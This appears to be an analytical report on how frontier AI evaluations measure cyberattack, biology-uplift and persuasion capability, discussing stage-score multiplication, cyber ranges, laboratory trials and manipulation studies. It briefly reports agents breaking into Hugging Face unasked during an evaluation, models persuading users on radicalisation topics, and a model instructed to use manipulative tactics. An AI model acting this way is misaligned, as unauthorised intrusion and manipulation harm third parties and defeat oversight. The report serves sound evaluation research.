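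Retries help only if the agent notices that it has failed and tries something different. According to AISI, many models used to be bad at this. They lost track of what they had done and recovered poorly from failures, so a bigger budget mostly meant a higher bill. Since November 2025, AISI and Irregular have found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

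Alternative routes also make the product of the stage scores too low. If there are three independent ways through a stage and the agent has a 50% chance with each, it gets through 87.5% of the time. A test that accepts only one of the three would score it at 50%. Over five such stages, the agent's chance of success is 51%, but the product of the test scores is 3%.

Multiplying stage scores can underestimate or overestimate how many attacks an agent completes, because each score is an average over targets that vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the targets are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds at each of two stages 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones. It scores 50% on both stages, and multiplying gives 25%, but it completes 41% of the attacks because its successes at the two stages fall mostly on the same targets. If instead every target is easy at one stage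 and hard at the other, the stage scores can still both be 50%, but the agent completes only 9% of the attacks. CyberBinGym's results weakly suggest this second pattern, since Codex exploited the largest share of programs in the group whose flaws were hardest to locate and trigger.

### The milestone method

Multiplying stage success rates has a statistical advantage when success is rare. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) relies on this advantage. Its milestone method divides a task into subtasks, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates.

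Suppose an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 10% of the time and therefore completes the task 1% of the time. In 100 full runs, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator would see about ten successes at each, and the typical error in the estimated completion rate would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.0.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems, and most runs used GPT-4o. For each task, they compared the milestone estimate with the success rate in 100 full runs. They started the later milestones from the model's own successful attempts at the previous milestone, instead of from a human-written solution as Phuong and colleagues had done. This change should remove most of the bias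 from clean handovers.

The accuracy of the estimates depended on how full runs were graded. If the method's 97.5% confidence intervals were accurate, the actual success rate would fall outside them about one time in 40. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the estimates were good, and the actual rate fell outside the interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks.

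The agents reached some correct answers by routes that the milestones did not cover. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each subtask depends on the one before, so the resulting bias would probably be larger for a task that an agent can approach in many ways.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for milestones that an agent never passes. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that would help. If the expert picks the option in position *i*, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even picking the top option halves the estimate, so an agent whose first suggestion was right ten times in a row would get an estimated success rate of one in 1,024. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, these estimates were much too low and had little correlation with the actual success rates.

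These experiments used models from 2024 on tasks that weren't attacks, so they don't show how large the bias would be in a cyber evaluation today. The cause of the bias probably matters more now, because stronger models can find more routes.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones is a good place to try the product rule because it has a fixed list of 32 steps. The agent has to collect login details and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected internal database. It starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in from outside.

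*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. But it credits the milestones an agent reaches within a full run and never restarts the agent from a prepared position. The agent always works with its own results, which avoids the problem of clean handovers.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished three of its 10 attempts. If its success rate had been the same at every step, that rate would be the 32nd root of 0.3, or about 96.3%. The average number of steps completed would then be

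0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² ≈ 18.

The actual average was 22 steps, which suggests that failures came late. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failed runs averaged nearly 18, compared with the 12 or so that a constant rate predicts.

Seven runs are too few to be sure. If the rate were constant, chance alone would produce a gap this large slightly more than one time in 20. Some of the late failures may also have happened because runs ran out of tokens, at steps no harder than the earlier ones. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

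Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps. If its success rate were the same at every step, that average would imply about a 95% chance of completing each step and a 22% chance of finishing a run, or about two of its ten runs. It finished none. This could be chance, since the probability of no finished runs at that rate is about 9%, but a few especially hard steps or a tight budget would also produce this pattern. The average number of steps completed is therefore a poor guide to how often a model finishes.

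AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts. Assuming the success rate is the same for every step, it rose from 96.3% to 98.4% per step. AISI's suite has 95 isolated tasks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The same increase on that suite would mean about two fewer failures.

Performance on the isolated tasks was a poor guide to performance on the range. Mythos Preview initially scored 73% on the expert-level tasks. An agent with a 73% chance of success at each of the range's 32 steps would finish about once in 24,000 attempts, but Mythos Preview finished in three of 10. Most steps in the range must be easier than an expert-level task, and the agent could retry after a failure. A stage score should be included in the product only if its tasks resemble the steps of the attack.

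The best models also scored similarly on the isolated tasks. In the comparison dig.watch reports, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Both did almost perfectly on the six longest isolated tasks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished three of 10 attempts in AISI's later count, compared with six for the newer Mythos Preview. That gap is larger, but with 10 attempts each, it could easily be due to chance.

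Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished the range. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't measure its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of 10 attempts.

Neither range had defenders who responded to the attack, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

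### Scenarios that branch

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark of multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. Irregular represents each incident as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires, and builds a new environment around it. Some environments include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who differ in how easily they are deceived. Because a tree has several branches, the benchmark can credit alternative routes.

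Irregular argues that a model often does well on separate tasks but fails when it has to put those tasks in order, choose between branches, or fix problems that its own actions caused. It writes that tests of separate tasks hide these failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". But if a model can do every task and can't combine them, its scores on the separate tasks overstate the risk rather than underestimate it.

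Scores on CyScenarioBench rose quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0%, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 59% and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

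Compounding may explain part of this. In a chain of ten steps, an agent with a 60% success rate per step finishes 0.6% of the time, and one with a 95% rate finishes 60% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps would therefore look like a long period with a completion rate near zero, followed by a sudden rise.

Some models with similar skill at separate tasks differ in their ability to combine them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was comparable in technical depth to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on well-defined tasks. But it solved no full scenarios, where the other three did better. Irregular attributes the difference to sustained execution over long chains in which each step depends on earlier ones. Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in Irregular's tests.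 Irregular says it kept better track of the attack and recovered more reliably from failed approaches.

Irregular treats this ability to plan and coordinate as a separate skill when it rates how hard a scenario is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* scores the difficulty of each step for a human, usually from 0 to 10, and combines the scores with the formula

difficulty = *O*/5 + ln(Σe^*s* − (*n* − 1)),

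where *s* is the difficulty of a step, *n* is the number of steps and *O* is a score for planning and coordination across the whole operation. The hardest step has the most influence, but a long series of easy steps also adds up. A single step rated 3.0 is easy, while 32 such steps come to 6.4, near the top of the medium range, before any points for planning.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation based on the known methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4, but the whole operation scores 5.4. Planning adds 0.8 of the two extra points, and the other nine steps add the remaining 1.2. The weight given to planning is Irregular's best estimate, so the formula isn't evidence of how much planning limits AI models in practice. The formula is mainly useful for showing which steps make a scenario difficult.

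### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardened range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in all 12 attempts, has no stage scores to multiply. It has no planted route and therefore no predefined list of steps, so the agent has to work out its own. Only an end-to-end test can measure success on a target like this.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that a technical fault cut short a twelfth. It adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 78%.

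The typical run was much slower and more expensive than the fastest one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

Several conditions limit what the result means for real networks:

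- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't apply to the versions the public can use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.
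- The network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

The configuration error matters most for the question of stages because it gave the agents part of what they would have gained by breaking in. The test may therefore provide little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to separate breaking in from what follows in the next version of the range, which will have one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold inside it.

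Irregular tested two of the same models on isolated tasks, which makes it possible to compare them across all three kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

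Sol failed about three-quarters of the scenarios and never solved Zero Energy, although its scores on the first two rows would suggest that it had nearly mastered cyberattacks. Astra scored only six and 15 points higher on those rows, which had little room left to show improvement, but it succeeded in the scenarios more than twice as often as Sol.

Multiplying the three isolated scores gives 41% for Sol and 52% for Astra. On CyScenarioBench, Sol scored 27% and Astra scored 59%, so the product is too high for Sol and slightly too low for Astra. Irregular didn't design the three sets of tasks as the stages of its scenarios, so there was no strong reason to expect a match. But the products differ by only 11 points, while the CyScenarioBench scores differ by 32, so an evaluator with only the isolated scores would have missed most of the change between the models.

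Evasion hardly improved from Sol to Astra, and Zero Energy barely tested it, because nobody was there to respond to an alarm. When defenders are present, the probability of completing each step must also be multiplied by the probability of not being caught and stopped. If defenders have a 2% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, even an agent that never makes a technical mistake completes the attack only 52% of the time. Retries also become risky, because each one gives the defenders another chance to notice. An agent that succeeds on an unwatched range by trying many things may do much worse on a watched network than an agent with the same range score that succeeds with a few well-chosen actions.

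For this reason, RAND recommends including active defenders in cyber evaluations. The ranges lack defenders, but agents have also completed an attack on real systems. During an evaluation in July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

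## Biology: knowing what to do and being able to do it

An AI agent that finds a software flaw can also write and run the exploit, because both tasks are done on a computer. In biology, a language model can propose a plan or suggest why an experiment failed, but execution requires a person or a machine to do the laboratory work.

To test execution in biology, evaluators usually have to run an uplift trial in a laboratory, and the result depends on the participants as well as the model.

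Such trials are slow. In an account published by METR (2026), an independent evaluator, a researcher who helped run the largest one reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks to test a finished model before its planned release, so most of what they know about a new model's biological abilities comes from tests of knowledge.

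### Tests of knowledge

The best-known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its questions concern practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, scored about 22%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

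Some newer tests go beyond question answering. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tools for tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed experts on it. When models scored below experts on such benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out danger. According to METR, they no longer can, because models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks.

A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a beginner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured that help with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of the two conditions. The longest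 tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The odds of a correct answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which put the assisted novices ahead of the experts. On a similar test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the assisted novices 25.3%.

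Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But a few participants had come across that test's questions online, so the difference may not reflect what people add to a model. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to do better.

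On one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, models gave novices no advantage. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, much of the help that models give on such a task is finding the right information, and giving participants that information removes this help. The evidence is weak, though, because the participants' instructions for this task accidentally left out a required section.

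The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference. About 90% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past them, though this is weaker evidence than if they had reported having none.

### How developers score written plans

AI companies also run planning trials, in which participants write a plan for a harmful biological project and experts grade it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent trial that compared novices who used the company's new model, Beam, with novices who used Kimi K3, which was already available. Graders used a rubric of 14 elements that a plan should contain to succeed in a laboratory.

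The trial was small, and one participant in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score. The others together scored about 10. A comparison of group averages would have depended mostly on whether that one person happened to be in the Kimi group or the Beam group. Reflection reports that the study is not statistically significant and that nobody tested whether the plans would work.

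Other planning trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, compares several. In a 2024 RAND trial with 15 teams, access to a language model made no significant difference to the plans. In Anthropic's trials a year later, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those without it, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which trained biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. Even their best plans were not fully workable.

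Plans can score higher on a rubric and still be unworkable, because a rubric adds up points, while a single mistake can make an experiment fail. Suppose a plan works only if all 14 elements are right, and a novice gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. The average score is 40%, but only about three plans in a million are fully correct. Doubling the average score to 80% raises that share to just 4%. Going from 80% to 95% is a smaller gain on the rubric, but it raises the share to 49%.

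Real elements are neither independent nor equally important, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that a ratio such as 2.53 means little unless the reader knows how good the plans were to begin with. A small ratio between two good sets of plans may matter a great deal, even though a large ratio between two poor sets may have no practical effect.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

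*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested execution directly. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the companies' safety filters were off.

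Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. They had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The study had five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was the share of participants who completed all of them. The other two tasks were a warm-up, handling small volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting), and an extension, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

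The percentages for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios and their 95% intervals come from the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
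| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Given five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

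A statistical analysis done after the trial combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with a slight disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

Models had a clearer effect on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached every step except the last one in molecular cloning. With the same participants, a company that scored these steps separately could have concluded that the models gave consistent uplift, while one that looked only at completed workflows would have found none.

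Multiplying stage scores also badly underestimated overall success on the core tasks. The product of the three rates was 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the model group, but the actual rates of completing all three tasks were several times higher, probably because the same capable people tended to succeed at more than one.

Most forecasters had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%.

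### The task that was supposed to be hard

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture with no teacher and no AI, even though it was supposed to be a good example of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is learned by doing and is hard to convey in words. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn by working beside someone experienced.

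Hong and colleagues describe the success rate for cell culture as much higher than anticipated, but before the trial they had assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed, and 55% did. They badly overestimated the success rates without models for molecular cloning and virus production, assuming 58.5% and 42% when the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

Cell culture was also the task where models seemed to help most. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

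Molecular cloning had the opposite pattern. The model group did slightly worse than the internet group, even though the task begins with a design problem that a participant can solve entirely on a computer, which should suit a language model.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer an explanation. They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went through the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as choosing the right components for the cloning task, but only 12 of them succeeded. Most people therefore seemed to know what to do but to lack the manual skill to do it.

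But many of the 56 had requested several components, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Judging by their last attempts, only 29 people had both the right components and the right method. The 60 participants who got as far as requesting materials therefore divide as follows:

- 31 attempted a design that could not have worked.
- 17 had a workable design but failed to carry it out.
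- 12 succeeded.

So almost two-thirds of these failures involved a wrong plan. The models had often given bad advice, and novices didn't know enough to notice. Of the people with a workable design, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

If a better model had given all 60 people a workable design and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who found the right design may also have been better at lab work. The main result would also have risen by less, because only 14 people in the model group succeeded at virus production. Unless more had succeeded at that task, at most 18% of the group could have completed all three core tasks.

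Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials with such models to find more uplift. That is plausible, but their evidence is about the quality of the models' advice, and they did not repeat the laboratory work.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The team asked ten of the laboratory's employees to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. None had experience of this kind of work. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

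Three of the five participants with the model completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which worked without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the internet group's four remaining participants failed. If the model had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time.

The paper reports that, after a second attempt, there were four successes out of five with the model and three out of five without it. The second figure may be wrong, since the text describes only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring its total to two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so even correct totals would not show what novices can do without that help.

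The pilot is more useful for its observations. The team first tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound, expecting beginners to prefer it, but participants found it distracting and went back to text. Its answers also repeatedly included an instruction to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The later set-up with o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

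Anthropic's laboratory study was just as small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists it as a controlled test with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the large trial with 2026 models. In November, Reflection said its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

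### Is tacit knowledge the main barrier?

The security scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case that execution is the main barrier to developing biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Her book examines past state and terrorist weapons programmes, several of which struggled despite having money, equipment and written information. She argues that the necessary knowledge is held by experienced people and by teams that have worked together, and is hard to pass on in documents. Secrecy and bad management make it even harder to pass on. On this view, a model that produces better documents would not remove the main barrier.

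In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as essential to developing a biological weapon. They point to people who carried out complex technical projects without formal training, and they divide weapon development into elements that someone could describe in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models could describe these elements accurately.

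Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think that "tacit knowledge" covers too many different skills. They and their colleagues at SecureBio rank these skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. As evidence that these are attainable, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual biological engineering competition. However, most of those people had teachers, and none had to work in secret.

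The large trial partly supports each side. The micropipetting and cell culture results fit the timescales that Jia and colleagues propose for basic skills, and they are evidence against treating all hands-on work as one high barrier. The cloning results also weaken the case for tacit knowledge, since more people failed because their design was wrong than because their technique was poor.

However, only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, and 17 people failed at cloning even though they had a workable design. The trial also barely tests Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisations. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory that others had built and stocked, so the trial could not show how hard it is to assemble a team or keep a project going.

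Brent and McKelvey's argument has a different weakness, which is that they knew what to ask the models and could recognise a good answer. The novices in the trial often lacked both skills, and they got bad advice from newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey had tested. A model may be able to state much of the relevant knowledge even if a beginner can't elicit it. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images, or used the models more, did better at cell culture.

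Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If videos can already teach a beginner to keep cells alive, the skill barrier is lower than many experts thought, but AI did not lower it. People on both sides of the debate tend to equate a low barrier with high AI uplift. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced.

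The evidence best supports a position between the two. Lack of hands-on skill stops many beginners, but in mid-2025 bad plans stopped many others, and models have since improved at planning. If novices with reliable advice still fail at similar rates in the next trial, the case for tacit knowledge as a barrier will be much stronger.

### What the trials leave out

The work in the large trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or use the product of one task in the next. Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks, especially cloning, and used a harmless virus that is easier to make than some dangerous ones. They also lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial, though before they knew which group each participant was in. The 5–7% of participants who completed the core tasks therefore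 did not show that they could make a dangerous virus.

Other features of the study probably led it to understate what models can contribute. The participants had eight weeks of half-days, were not allowed to study outside the sessions, and received only four hours of training in using language models. A determined person could take longer and learn to use the models better. The models were from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last weeks.

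The participants were also all beginners. People with some training could ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so a model might help them more, but they would also need less help. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

These biases do not simply cancel out. Supplying the materials raises the success rate in both groups, so the absolute rates overestimate the real danger. It could raise or lower the measured uplift, depending on how much a model would help people obtain the materials. Using older models and inexperienced users, in contrast, mainly reduces the difference between the groups.

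Repeating the trial with new models would remove one of these problems, but the new trial would need more participants. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial of the same size would probably find no significant difference in either year. Their earlier forecasts were far too high, but these could be too low, given the improvements that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

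### Machines instead of hands

A laboratory robot could reduce the need for human skill. In a test reported in *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which used them to complete a standard DNA procedure. The model performed both discovery and execution, as it would in a software test.

Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have gone further with AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells.

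Requesting an experiment from an automated laboratory may require very little practical skill, but building and maintaining the laboratory requires a lot. A trial that gave novices access to one would therefore measure something different from the 2025 trial, and its result would apply only to attackers who could get similar access.

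## Persuasion: when success depends on other people

An evaluator can test an exploit by running it. In a biology trial, people do the work, but the evaluator can still check whether they succeeded by examining a dish of cells. Persuasion is harder to score because success requires a change in another person, who may ignore the message, argue back, or agree and then do nothing.

Persuading people on a large scale takes five stages:

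1. choosing an audience and an argument
2. producing the message
3. reaching people and getting them to pay attention
4. changing what they believe
5. changing what they do.

Choosing an audience and an argument is discovery, and the rest is execution. A language model can produce a plan and a message by itself, but the later steps depend on other people, so an evaluator can't score them from the model's output. The sequence is also less strict than in a cyberattack. For example, someone who already agrees with a petition may sign it without changing their mind.

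One easy substitute for measuring a message's effects is to ask people how persuasive it seems. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed o1 as a "medium" persuasion risk. It cites earlier research showing that these ratings rarely correlate with how many minds a message changes. Another substitute is to have a second language model play the audience, but many researchers doubt that models imitate human beliefs well enough.

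### Trying to persuade and succeeding

The Attempt to Persuade Eval avoids the problem by scoring only whether a model tries to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. They tell one model to argue for a statement. A second model plays a user who rejects it, and a third judges whether the first model's latest message is an attempt to persuade. The software can also track the simulated user's beliefs, but the reported experiments did not use this feature.

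Many of the models often tried to persuade the user on topics such as radicalisation, although they always refused direct requests for help with the same harmful acts. The test measures willingness rather than ability, because a clumsy argument counts as much as a brilliant one. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone would be convinced. Kowal and colleagues argue that attempts matter even when they fail, because an argument that leaves one person unmoved may convince another, and a model can easily repeat it.

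Google DeepMind measured both attempts at manipulation and their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the model or read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

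The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate anyone, and instructed it not to deceive. In the policy studies, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's.

Despite this difference in tactics, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four measured outcomes. Both changed policy opinions more often than the cards did. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies. In the other studies, explicit instructions to manipulate did increase persuasion on some outcomes, strengthening more people's existing views about investments and leading more people to switch sides on supplements.

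The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These correlations don't show which tactics work. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

Persuasion also depends on the audience. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A persuasion score measures a model with a particular group of people, much as a cyber score measures a model with its scaffold.

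Neither test shows how well a model could persuade real people to do something seriously harmful. Kowal and colleagues tested dangerous topics on simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues used real people but invented the charities, funds and supplements, because causing real harm would have been unethical.

### Changing what people believe

Studies of political conversations have much larger samples. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model,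 training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

These experiments also tested part of the discovery stage. The researchers gave some models information about the person they were talking to, including the person's existing opinion and reasons for it. In some conditions, the information also included details such as age and political party. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

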